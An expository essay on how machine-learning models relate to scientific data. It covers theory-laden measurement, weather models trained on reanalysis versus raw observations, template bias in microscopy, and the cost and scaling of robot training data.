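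The best candidate for a new finding comes from Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which examined a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all of them closely tracked the length of the fragments. Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpreting AI models, had expected the model to rely on chemical marks on the DNA instead. It then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. In a separate group of 25 people, this classifier had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for one based on the chemical marks.

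Researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, so the new part is the link to Alzheimer's. With so few people, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.95. Goodfire also warns that the lengths might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, the company calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from studying a model's internals. That description is too strong for a result that no laboratory experiment has yet explained. So far, no internal feature seems to have led to a new biological finding that a later experiment confirmed.

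### Scientific models as tools

A language model can use a scientific model even if no one knows how the scientific model works. For example, it could send AlphaGenome a DNA variant, receive a prediction that the variant probably makes a gene less active in the liver, and combine this with information from text about liver disease. Some developers are already building such systems. The Picower Institute at MIT describes one that pairs AI agents with a model that predicts a person's risk of Alzheimer's and the likely effects of changes in diet or medicine.

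A language model that calls an orbit predictor can find out where Mars will be, but it doesn't gain the knowledge behind the prediction, so the answer won't help it with tides. Newton's law fits in one line of text, and a language model that has the law can apply it to tides, rockets and planets nobody has simulated. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) argues for going further than tools by training a single model on data from many sciences, since most scientific models are confined to one field. Such a model might apply what it learns in one field to another, but the orbit experiments suggest that this won't happen automatically.

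A language model could also run experiments on the tool. It could generate hundreds of orbits with an orbit predictor and run symbolic regression on their sizes and periods. It would probably find Kepler's third law, because the predicted positions are accurate. But this works only for quantities that the tool predicts well. If the language model used the model that Vafa and colleagues had adapted to predict forces, it could end up with F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

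## Is measurement data free of human theory?

The records of Mars that Kepler inherited from Tycho Brahe already depended on some theory. Brahe had corrected readings taken near the horizon for the way air bends light, using a table he had worked out himself. Philosophers call this dependence on theories and choices theory-ladenness. It matters for the novelty claim because a model trained on measurement data might relearn people's theories instead of finding something they don't know.

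### Observing with a theory

According to *Theory-ladenness*, the physicist Pierre Duhem was probably the first to propose that observation depends on theory. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Duhem imagines a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swing while a mirror on it throws a band of light along a ruler. Asked what he is doing, the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. To infer the resistance from the movement of the light, he has to accept a good deal of electrical theory.

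Norwood Russell Hanson extended the point from instruments to eyesight. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he imagines Brahe and Kepler watching the dawn together. The same light reaches their eyes, but Brahe, who thinks the Sun circles the Earth, sees the Sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn tied such differences to paradigms, the shared theories, methods and examples that guide a field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) retells his comparison of two people studying a pendulum. A follower of Aristotle would record the weight of the swinging stone, the height it was raised to and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo attended to the pendulum's length, its angle and the time per swing. A model trained on the Aristotelian's notebook could not learn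 that longer pendulums swing more slowly, because the notebook doesn't record length.

Other philosophers studied what scientists do with their readings after taking them. Patrick Suppes argued in "Models of Data" (1962) that scientists usually test a theory against a model they build from the data, such as an average with an error range, rather than against the raw readings. James Bogen and James Woodward (1988) distinguished data from phenomena. Lead's melting point, about 327.5 °C, is a phenomenon that a theory of metals might explain. The individual thermometer readings are data, and they scatter for reasons that no theory of metals covers. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his data included vibrations from his teacher's heavy footsteps on the stairs outside. A model trained to predict those recordings could lower its error by learning to predict the effects of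 the footsteps as well as the nerve activity.

### From the thermometer to the phone camera

Human theory and choices can enter measurement data at four points, as they do at a weather station. People first choose what to measure and where, such as the air temperature two meters above the ground at an airport. The instrument then converts a signal into a measurement. An electronic thermometer, for example, measures the electrical resistance of a wire, and a formula converts that to degrees. Software cleans the record, perhaps by deleting a reading of 60 °C in January. Finally, someone may label the data, for instance by classifying a recorded storm as a hurricane.

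A phone video goes through the same stages. The person holding the phone chooses where to point it and when to start. Each spot on a typical sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, colors that suit human eyes. The camera therefore measures one color per pixel and estimates the other two from neighboring pixels. Software then sharpens edges, adjusts the brightness and discards detail that people seldom notice. Common video formats store color for only one pixel in four. The person who uploads the video supplies a title. The video doesn't record the ultraviolet markings that guide bees into many flowers, so a model can't learn about them from garden videos, however many it trains on.

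### Weather that nobody measured

Most leading AI weather models learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, usually ECMWF's ERA5. It gives hourly values for temperature, wind and other variables over decades at every point on a global grid, although most of those points had no instrument.

ECMWF fills the grid by data assimilation. A physics-based model forecasts the weather a few hours ahead, and a program then moves the forecast toward the observations that came in. For a single quantity, the simplest rule is

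analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = P/(P + R)

P is the expected squared error of the forecast, and R is that of the observation. Suppose the forecast for a valley is 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. A thermometer there reads 13 °C, which has a typical error of 2 degrees as an estimate for the whole valley. K is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the reanalysis records 10.6 °C. Where no observation is close enough to correct the forecast, the reanalysis records the forecast itself. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that AI models trained on such data implicitly learn the physical relationships that filled the gaps.

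Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) note in *WeatherNext 3* that AI models also inherit the known biases of reanalyses in rainfall and surface temperature. The ERA5 reanalysis uses less than 5 percent of the available observations, according to *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, a set of ECMWF slides by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026).

But the physics model can also be the best source available. Rasp and colleagues trained part of WeatherNext 3, Google DeepMind's newest weather model, to predict weather station readings. Its predictions were strongly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The team then added 2,000 "pseudo-stations" per hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. This greatly reduced the biases without making the model less accurate at real stations left out of its training. The corrected predictions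 for the Andes are hard to check against anything except the physics model, though, because the region has so few thermometers.

### Bond lengths from a table

Crystallographers have a similar shortage of data. X-rays passing through a protein crystal produce a pattern of spots, and a detector records how bright each spot is. In refinement, software adjusts the positions of the atoms in a model until the spots they would produce match the measured ones. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms heavier than hydrogen, and so about 7,200 coordinates, but at a resolution of 3 Å a typical crystal yields only about 6,000 independent measurements.

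The software therefore also penalizes unlikely chemistry. In simplified form, it minimizes

E = E_data + w Σ (b − b₀)²/σ²

where E_data measures the mismatch with the spots, b is a bond length or angle in the model, b₀ is its expected value, σ is the usual spread and w sets how much the chemistry counts. Chemists expect a single bond between two carbon atoms to be about 1.53 Å long, give or take 0.02. If the spots favor 1.59 Å, the penalty is (0.06/0.02)², or 9, before multiplying by w. When the data are poor, the bond ends up close to 1.53 Å almost regardless of what was in the crystal.

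Assuming standard bond lengths is reasonable, because chemists measured them in crystals of small molecules, which give much better data. But AlphaFold's predictions have normal bond lengths partly because crystallographers put those lengths into its training data, so the predictions are not independent evidence about bonds. The overall folds depend less on this assumption, since a table of bond lengths doesn't determine which way a long chain turns.

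Crystallographers can also catch their own errors by hiding some of the diffraction spots, usually 5 to 10 percent, from the software and checking how well the finished structure predicts them. A structure can fail this test even if its chemistry is perfect.

### Einstein from noise

Sometimes the assumption supplies the whole result. Electron microscope pictures of frozen molecules are so faint that researchers have to average many thousands of them. They must first line the pictures up, often by comparing each one with a template, which is a guess at what the molecule looks like.

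*Einstein from Noise* (2024) analyzes the case where the template is a portrait of Einstein and the pictures contain only noise. A program shifts each picture to where it best matches the portrait, then averages the shifted pictures. The average resembles Einstein rather than the uniform gray one would expect.

A picture of four pixels in a row shows why. The template has a bright first pixel and three dark ones, and every pixel in the noisy pictures is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shifting a noisy picture to best match the template always moves its brightest pixel to the front, and the others wrap around. The largest of four such numbers averages about 1.03, so the other three average about −0.34. The averaged picture is therefore about (1.03, −0.34, −0.34, −0.34), which has the template's pattern of one bright pixel followed by three dark ones.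 Averaging a million pictures instead of a thousand doesn't help, because averaging removes the randomness but not the effect of choosing the best match.

Portraits are more complicated, but the same thing happens. An image can be broken down into waves, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) describes earlier work by Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, which explains that the result resembles the template because it keeps the template's phases, even though the strengths of the waves differ. Crystallographers face a related risk because their detectors don't record phases. They often take the phases from the structure of a similar protein, and the resulting picture tends to look like that protein.

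This effect played a prominent part in a dispute over the structure of an HIV molecule, according to *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025). Richard Henderson explained how using a template to pick out particles could produce a convincing three-dimensional map from noise, and Marin van Heel demonstrated it with random images. An AI model trained on such maps would learn the template as if it were the molecule's structure.

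The remedy is to test the procedure when the expected answer is absent. Researchers can align the same pictures to a different face and see whether the result changes to match that face. James Chadwick ran a similar test during a dispute about radioactivity with a rival laboratory, whose assistants reported seeing flashes from particles hitting a screen. Without telling them, he sometimes arranged the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen. They still reported flashes at nearly the same rate.

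### Could the answer have come out differently?

Even if theory shapes all measurement data, a model trained on it isn't necessarily confined to the human frame, because a theory can shape a measurement without deciding its result. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he measured the charge on drops of oil. As Woodward points out in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the measurements might still have shown that it doesn't. In the 1880s Albert Michelson built an instrument to measure the Earth's speed through the aether, a substance that physicists thought carried light. The design assumed that the aether existed, but the expected shift in the light never appeared, and physicists came to regard the result as evidence against the aether.

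Readings can also outlast the theory behind them. Joseph Priestley tested gases by mixing them with nitric oxide over water and noting how far the water rose. He thought the change showed how much phlogiston, a supposed substance of fire, the gas contained. Antoine Lavoisier thought it showed the amount of oxygen, but he reported the same water levels. A model trained on the water levels would inherit neither theory, while one trained on a column headed "phlogiston content" would inherit Priestley's label, though it might still predict the numbers perfectly.

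*Terminal obsession* argues more generally that scientists can trace an observation back through the process that produced it, and so control and remove the influence of any particular theory. For example, astronomers once timed stars by pressing a button when they saw one cross a line. Each had a slightly different delay, which they could measure and correct for. Because of corrections like this, no single assumption has to be permanent. But they remove one influence at a time, usually by relying on other theories, so they don't produce theory-free data.

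Data collected for one purpose may also contain regularities that nobody was looking for, such as signs of a patient's sex in retinal photographs.

The strong claim is much closer to the truth for things that were never recorded or that someone threw away. In 1912 Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his data on one oil drop. After calculating a charge that didn't fit the others, he wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out, without explaining why. A model trained only on the published drops could not learn about that one, though historians could because the notebook survived. Nobody can recover the collisions that CERN's trigger discards. A model may still infer some of what is missing if it leaves traces in other records, but there may be no way to check the inference without the missing data.

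Arthur Worthington's study of splashes shows both how human theory can shape data and how measurement can correct it. In 1875 he began drawing the splashes of falling drops from what he saw in brief flashes of light, and the drawings he selected were symmetrical. Photographs in 1894 showed irregular splats. When he went back to his old drawings, he found that he had also drawn some irregular splashes and dismissed them as accidents. A model trained on the drawings he selected would have learned his idea of a splash, which training on the photographs could have corrected.

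### The theory-free ideal

Some enthusiasts mistakenly expect machine learning to free science from theory altogether. The philosopher Mel Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this the theory-free ideal. For example, a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard method as searching a large dataset for patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from".

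Andrews replies that machine learning is a form of induction (inference from a limited number of cases to new ones), and that induction always needs assumptions. The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science make a similar point mathematically. Suppose a weather station records wet, dry, wet, dry. Of all possible records that begin this way, half continue with a wet day and half with a dry one. If every record were equally likely, no method could predict the fifth day better than a coin toss. Predicting "wet" requires assuming that regular patterns tend to continue.

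According to Andrews, theory also enters when people formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because its designers explicitly used what biologists knew. Andrews warns that researchers who suppress their assumptions risk mistaking a statistical quirk for a discovery, as in the Einstein experiment.

This is right, but Andrews counts any background knowledge or concept of the subject as theory, and in that sense no science could be theory-free, with or without machine learning. Andrews also denies that induction can be more or less theory-driven. Yet a weather model trained on reanalysis differs from one trained on instrument readings, because only the reanalysis contains the output of a physics model. Comparing the two can show what that physics contributes.

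### Forecasts straight from the instruments

ECMWF has been making this comparison with its system GraphDOP, introduced in *GraphDOP* (2024). GraphDOP takes 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments, and predicts what such instruments will read over the next 12 hours. Like DeepMind's models, it repeats this step to forecast further ahead. It never receives reanalysis data, in training or afterward. In *AI-DOP* (2026), Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, for June 2022.

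Two other systems use observations differently. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsCast, which covers only one region at a time and also avoids all output from physics models. WeatherNext 3 combines ECMWF's analyses with raw satellite images and station readings. The table also includes AIFS, ECMWF's own reanalysis-trained model, with results from ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026).

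| System | Trained on | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDOP | Observations | IFS | Near the ground: better on temperature until day 4 and on wind until day 10. Higher up, outside the tropics: similar for 24–36 hours, then worse |
| ObsCast | Observations | HRRR, an American physics-based model | Generally better near the ground for up to 18 hours, but slightly worse on temperature after 14 |
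| AIFS | Reanalysis and analyses | IFS | Errors 5–15 percent lower on most measures in the medium range |
| WeatherNext 3 | Both | WeatherNext 2, which learned temperature from analyses alone | Temperature error up to 30 percent lower at stations it hadn't trained on |

ECMWF scored GraphDOP and AIFS against the same physics-based model, the IFS, but over different periods, so they can only be compared indirectly. Higher in the atmosphere, AIFS beats the IFS, while GraphDOP falls behind the IFS after about a day, so training on reanalysis still seems to have a clear advantage there. Zhao and colleagues likewise write that global models trained only on observations trail operational physics-based forecasts, whereas models trained on reanalysis have overtaken those forecasts.

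GraphDOP's results are more impressive near the ground, where its temperature error started at 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS at the same resolution. Part of this lead may come from the test, since GraphDOP trained on station readings and could learn their peculiarities, while the IFS predicts averages over a grid square. Testing in June may also have helped, because GraphDOP's errors are higher in winter. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions, such as snow.

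The physics model also has the advantage that, in assimilation, each forecast carries forward information from earlier observations. A longer window of observations might reduce this advantage. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026) measures the value of such memory in a toy system with one changing quantity and noisy readings. An estimate from the latest reading alone had an expected squared error of 0.49. Using about ten readings lowered the error to 0.24, the same as using all past readings. GraphDOP's successor, AIFS-DOP, takes in two days of observations before it forecasts.

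But more observations can't make up for missing instruments. ObsCast's errors grew along the northern edge of the United States, where weather was moving in from Canada and the model had too little information about it. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) found that adding ERA5 data improved satellite-based cloud forecasts at every lead time, especially when the test included the edge of the map where weather enters. Judging by WeatherNext 3, the best approach for now is to use both the physics and the raw readings.

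### What people still decide

Leaving out reanalysis removes one large source of theory, but many human choices remain. Governments, airports and companies decide where to put instruments. One collection used to train WeatherNext 3 comes from about 15,000 stations, mostly in Europe and North America. Engineers choose which wavelengths a satellite detects and how to convert its signal into a measurement. GraphDOP's developers still filter out bad readings and decide how heavily to weight errors in temperature relative to errors in wind.

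They also have to decide what to do when a satellite fails or a new one replaces it. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that a forecasting system that depends entirely on observations would be vulnerable to such interruptions and changes in calibration. If a sensor slowly drifts, for example, a model trained only on its readings might learn the drift as a change in the weather. A physics-based model provides a separate prediction to check the sensor against.

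Physicists who detect gravitational waves use Einstein's theory of gravity to extract a signal from their data, then subtract the signal and check whether what remains looks like noise. If it doesn't, the theory may not fully account for the data. Weather centers could run a similar check with machine learning, because assimilation already calculates the difference between each observation it uses and the physics model's forecast. Any pattern a machine-learning model could predict in those differences would reflect either something the physics model doesn't capture or a faulty instrument, and people would have to work out which.

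## What would it cost to gather robot data on the scale of text?

Gathering robot data on the scale of text would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, by a rough estimate. Weather models could learn from readings that governments had collected for decades, but robot developers have no such archive, because hardly anyone saved detailed records of robots at work until companies began paying for them. Developers may need less data than this, because video of people at work can replace some of it, and models trained on text and images have already learned a lot that is useful to a robot.

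### Watching and acting

Interaction data can distinguish causation from correlation, which passive recordings often can't. Suppose a kitchen bin has a pedal, and in every video the cook steps on the pedal and touches the lid at the same moment. A model trained on 10,000 of these clips can predict perfectly that the lid will open, but the clips don't show whether the foot or the hand opens it. A robot can find out in one try by pressing the pedal without touching the lid.

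If the pedal sometimes sticks, one try isn't enough. The robot could toss two coins before each attempt, one to decide whether to press the pedal and one to decide whether to touch the lid. The coins make the two actions unrelated, so if the lid opens more often when the robot presses the pedal, the pedal must be the reason.

Video can sometimes resolve the question too, since a cook with full hands will use only the pedal. Robot recordings can leave the same ambiguity as the video if the person steering the robot makes it press the pedal and touch the lid every time. The advantage of interaction data therefore depends on varied actions, including mistakes.

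### What each method records

In teleoperation, a person uses controls to move a robot through a task, such as folding a towel. The recording combines camera images with the position of every joint. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that a model then learns to predict the robot's next action from the current images and joint positions. These data match the robot's abilities exactly, but each hour of recording requires a robot and a person. Operators often can't feel what the robot touches, so their movements are clumsy. As far as Potter knows, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. China has large centers for this work, where a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI watched men use virtual reality headsets to make humanoid robots open fridges and sweep up trash.

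A person can demonstrate a task directly with hand-held grippers, which are tools shaped like a robot's gripper. Sensors record how the gripper moves, and the person can feel the object and work at normal speed. The recording covers only the gripper, so it may include a reach that no robot arm could make. The robotics company Generalist records some of its demonstrations this way, according to its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*.

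First-person video needs only a camera on someone's head, chest or wrist. The startup Memories.ai pays people to wear a 45-gram camera while they cook, stock shelves or repair equipment (Shao 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). The video shows how someone grips a cup but not how hard. A head camera can also miss the moment when a hand touches an object, so developers ask for wrist footage as well. Software has to estimate where the hands were, and developers then have to adapt those movements to the robot. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley data company, found that hands often left the view of its early cameras when people moved their heads, so it switched to a headset with a 270-degree view (钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*).

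A simulator records every position and force exactly, but its physics is approximate, which is good enough for walking. The robot company Figure trained a virtual copy of its humanoid through millions of attempts, and the physical robot could then walk. Handling objects is harder, because small errors in friction or contact matter more. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different scenes, and a real robot trained on this data could put an apple on a plate. They didn't attempt cloth, rope or food.

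Learning by trial and error in a simulator also requires the robot to succeed occasionally. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot needed 50 hours to learn to hammer a nail, even though it earned points for partial progress such as touching the hammer. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours.

Robots already at work record real tasks, real objects and their own failures. But they only record jobs that robots already do. Companies also save little of this data, partly because a robot that welds the same car part all day adds almost no variety.

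### From hundreds of hours to millions

Early shared collections came from universities. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) reports that Open X-Embodiment combines more than 60 datasets from different institutions, and that Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used over 10,000 hours of data for its π0 model. DROID, a widely used 2024 collection of teleoperated tasks, has about 350 hours.

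Much larger collections appeared once companies began recording people instead of robots. *EgoScale* (2026) and *DreamDojo* both trained models on first-person video, and Dyna Robotics announced in August 2026 that it had trained a model on more than a million hours of it. The companies' totals are self-reported.

| Collection | Hours | Mainly records |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Teleoperated robots |
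| ABC-130K, the largest open robot dataset in September 2026 | 3,500 | Robots |
| Physical Intelligence, for π0 | Over 10,000 | Robots |
| *EgoScale* | 20,854 | People |
| *DreamDojo* | 44,000 | People |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | People wearing or holding devices |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | People wearing or holding devices |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | Over 1 million | People |
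| Memories.ai, first month of its platform | Over 1 million | People |
| Maxinsights, November 2026 | Nearly 2 million | People |

Memories.ai and Dyna Robotics are each aiming for 10 million hours. Some of these hours may overlap, because Memories.ai and Maxinsights sell recordings to robot developers.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots will take much longer than chatbots to learn from data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), an editorial for *Science Robotics*, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data and had taken nearly a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the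 vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

LeCun's figures give a similar result for text alone. He estimates that reading 30 trillion tokens would take 400,000 years at nine hours a day, which is 150,000 years without breaks. At that rate, Goldberg's 100,000 years would correspond to 20 trillion tokens, or 877 million hours of reading. Goldberg's one year of robot data is 8,766 hours, close to the 10,000 hours used to train π0.

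But the comparison treats an hour of robot data as equal to an hour of reading. At LeCun's pace, a person reads about 23,000 tokens an hour, while an hour of video can contain 920,000 tokens, so 33 million hours of video would match the text he counted. This token count probably overstates how much information the video contains. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel that successive moments of robot data are so closely related that their raw size is misleading. He preferred to compare his company's data with the datasets used for multimodal training, which he thought were 10 to 100 times larger.

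A developer could also base the amount of data on what robots need to do. 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* reports that Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot company AgiBot forecasts that the industry will need about 100 million hours of data before robots can follow open-ended instructions and succeed at common tasks 70 to 80 percent of the time without extra training.

Goldberg's least realistic assumption is that collection never speeds up. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week by November 2025, and Maxinsights can collect up to 450,000 hours a month. The table shows how many years it would take to reach each of the three targets at each rate.

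| Rate of collection | 877 million hours | 100 million hours | 33 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of data a year (Goldberg) | 100,000 | 11,000 | 3,800 |
| 10,000 hours a week (Generalist) | 1,700 | 190 | 63 |
| 450,000 hours a month (Maxinsights) | 160 | 19 | 6 |
| The Maxinsights rate, doubling every year | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The gap therefore ranges from 3 to 100,000 years. The rows below the first rely mostly on recordings of people, whereas Goldberg counts only video paired with a robot's motion commands. He considers internet video too imprecise to replace those commands, because software can't reliably recover exact hand and finger movements from it. Video from cameras chosen for the purpose works better, but it doesn't include motor commands either.

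### A price per useful hour

The cost of robot data can be estimated as

cost per useful hour = (wages + machine cost per hour)/usable fraction

If a teleoperation station costs $50,000 and lasts three years at 2,000 hours a year, it costs about $8.33 an hour. With an operator paid $20 an hour, each recorded hour costs about $28.33. If half the recordings are usable, a usable hour costs about $57. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the usable share is a guess because Potter says "a fraction" without giving a number. If the station cost twice as much, a usable hour would cost about $73.

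If a wearable rig for recording people costs $600 and lasts 1,000 hours, it adds only 60 cents an hour, so nearly all the cost is wages.

Maxinsights forecasts annual recurring revenue of about $250 million. At its peak rate it would record 5.4 million hours a year, so its customers would be paying about $46 for each hour recorded, a price that covers processing, labels and profit. The true price per hour could be higher if Maxinsights usually records below its peak rate, or lower if it sells the same hours to several customers.

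| Method and assumptions | Per useful hour | 33 million hours | 100 million hours | 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, $20 wage, a quarter usable | $113 | $3.7 billion | $11 billion | $99 billion |
| Teleoperation, $20 wage, half usable | $57 | $1.9 billion | $5.7 billion | $50 billion |
| Wearable rig, $20 wage, half usable | $41 | $1.4 billion | $4.1 billion | $36 billion |
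| Wearable rig, $5 wage, half usable | $11 | $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Maxinsights' implied price | $46 | $1.5 billion | $4.6 billion | $41 billion |

Switching from robots to wearable rigs saves much less than cutting the wage from $20 to $5 an hour, because somebody still has to be paid for every hour of recording. Recording people at jobs they are already paid for could be cheaper still, though their employers and coworkers would have to agree.

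These totals are large, but the AI industry could afford them. OpenAI's operating losses reportedly came to $10.9 billion in a single recent quarter (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*), and $50 billion is less than five times that. Finding enough people to record the data might be harder. Maxinsights has about 4,000 collectors, and its peak rate is about 110 hours a month per collector. To record 877 million hours in ten years at that pace, a company would need about 65,000 collectors.

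The estimate leaves out rent, managers and storage. It also assumes that the billionth hour is as easy to find as the first, even though developers mostly want variety. Memories.ai's chief executive says customers increasingly ask for more kinds of workplace, task and camera angle. Videos of two people making coffee in different kitchens still add something, but the thousandth video of the same kitchen probably adds very little.

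### How much another hour helps

Scaling laws suggest what all this data would buy. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company fits its models' error with

L = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the error in predicting the next action after training on a particular task, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are fitted to that task. Unlike the formula for language models, this one has no floor, so it implies that enough data could reduce the error to almost nothing. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would leave 79 percent of the error, and a hundred times as much would leave 63 percent.

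Generalist also found that more pretraining data raised success rates on real robots, but a model with one billion parameters stopped benefiting early, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. The company says that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. In one of its comparisons, combining two kinds of recordings from the same supplier gave a higher prediction error than using either kind alone, although it improved another measure.

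*EgoScale* reports a similar pattern for first-person video, in which error falls by a roughly constant amount each time the data grow by the same factor. Dyna Robotics measured success rates directly. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, it pretrained a model on increasing amounts of human video, trained each version further on robot data, and tested it on 14 tasks:

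| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 53% |

The score rose by an average of 11 points for each tenfold increase in hours. If that continued, it would reach about 75 percent at 100 million hours, in line with Yao's forecast, and 85 percent at 877 million. But each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the last. At Maxinsights' implied price, going from 1 million to 10 million hours would cost about $400 million, and going from 10 million to 100 million about $4 billion.

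Four data points are too few to support such a long projection, and averages can hide sudden changes. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the model scored zero with up to 100,000 hours of data and 90 percent with a million. If that task was one of the 14, it accounts for about six of the eight points gained in the last step.

### Can human hours replace robot hours?

Human video can replace a good deal of robot data, but it is uncertain how much robot data a model needs first. Physical Intelligence added human video to the final training of a model that had already learned from many robots (*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs*, 2025). In one task, the robot data showed how to put eggs in cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by color. Adding the video roughly doubled the model's performance across four tasks of this kind.

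With little or no robot pretraining, the model represented human hands and robot arms very differently, and human video helped much less. As the robot data grew more varied, the two representations became more similar. This suggests that robot data makes human video more useful, as Levine expected.

Generalist seems to have avoided this requirement. The company says it pretrained GEN-1, its April 2026 model, without any robot data, using half a million hours of data from devices people wore. After about an hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 averaged a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor averaged 64 percent, and models without pretraining averaged 19 percent. Generalist says some tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent. GEN-1 also used better training methods, including practice with rewards, so the extra data explain only part of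 the gain.

The two results are compatible. Physical Intelligence used ordinary video with estimated hand positions, while Generalist designed its devices to capture movements that a robot could learn from. Generalist also had far more human data. Neither company has published how many hours of human data are equivalent to one hour of robot data. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of the two.

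The amount of new data needed for each task is also falling. Generalist's GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Across ten short tasks, it succeeded 59 percent of the time, and 83 percent after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's model folded laundry on a new robot without any laundry data from that robot. If models can recombine skills in this way, developers would not have to record every task on every robot.

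Knowledge from text and images may further reduce the need for robot data. Levine's team built π0 by adding a part that controls motors to a model that could already handle language and pictures. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers expected robotics to advance by building on Sora, the company's video generator. They have since found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, can control robots directly, and in November the company moved its robotics researchers into other teams. Shao reports surprising performance on some tasks but gives no success rates, so it's hard to tell how much robot data this approach can replace.

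### Robots that collect data as they work

Levine thinks the question to ask is how much data a robot needs to get started, not how much it will eventually need. Once a robot does useful work, that work can pay for collecting its data, and a better robot gets more work, which produces more data. Once Physical Intelligence's robots were good enough, his team could also improve them by giving spoken instructions, such as "put the cup in the sink", instead of moving the robots' arms.

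Deepak Pathak, who runs the robot startup Skild, told Understanding AI that gathering robot data is a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot has to be useful before anyone will deploy it, and making it useful probably takes a lot of data. Goldberg proposes making up for missing data with conventional engineering, such as hand-written methods for planning movements. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sells package-sorting machines that combine data with this kind of engineering. In four years, the machines collected 22 years of data while sorting over 100 million packages.

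That is about 190,000 hours, and customers were paying for the work. To reach 877 million hours, a company would need about 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day for a year. But the data from a sorting machine is mostly about packages. Ambi has used its data to help with stacking them, which is a different skill in the same setting but still very different from housework.

Driving is the closest test of Levine's argument. Waymo's driverless taxis collect data as they carry passengers, and people guide the cars remotely in unfamiliar situations. Goldberg says this has improved the cars and helped them learn related skills, such as merging on highways. But Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and developing a useful service took far longer than the early demonstrations suggested.

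Levine argues that household robots can start sooner. Perception software is much better than it was in 2009, and language models can supply some common sense, such as what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign. A robot that folds a shirt badly can also try again, whereas a car may be unable to recover from a driving mistake.

People already drive cars, so a company can record skilled driving without paying the drivers. But people don't already wash dishes with robot arms, so the equivalent recordings for housework have to come from paid operators or from people using their own hands.

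### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Automated laboratories apply the same idea to science. Robots carry out experiments, instruments measure the results, and software uses those results to choose the next experiment. The data therefore show what happens when a particular ingredient or temperature changes.

One well-known example is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023 its builders reported that it had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds. At that rate, about 21 recipes a day, one such laboratory would need more than 23 years to produce one result for every structure the Protein Data Bank held in 2021. OpenBind, the British project to measure proteins bound to small molecules, plans to produce about 270 structures a day.

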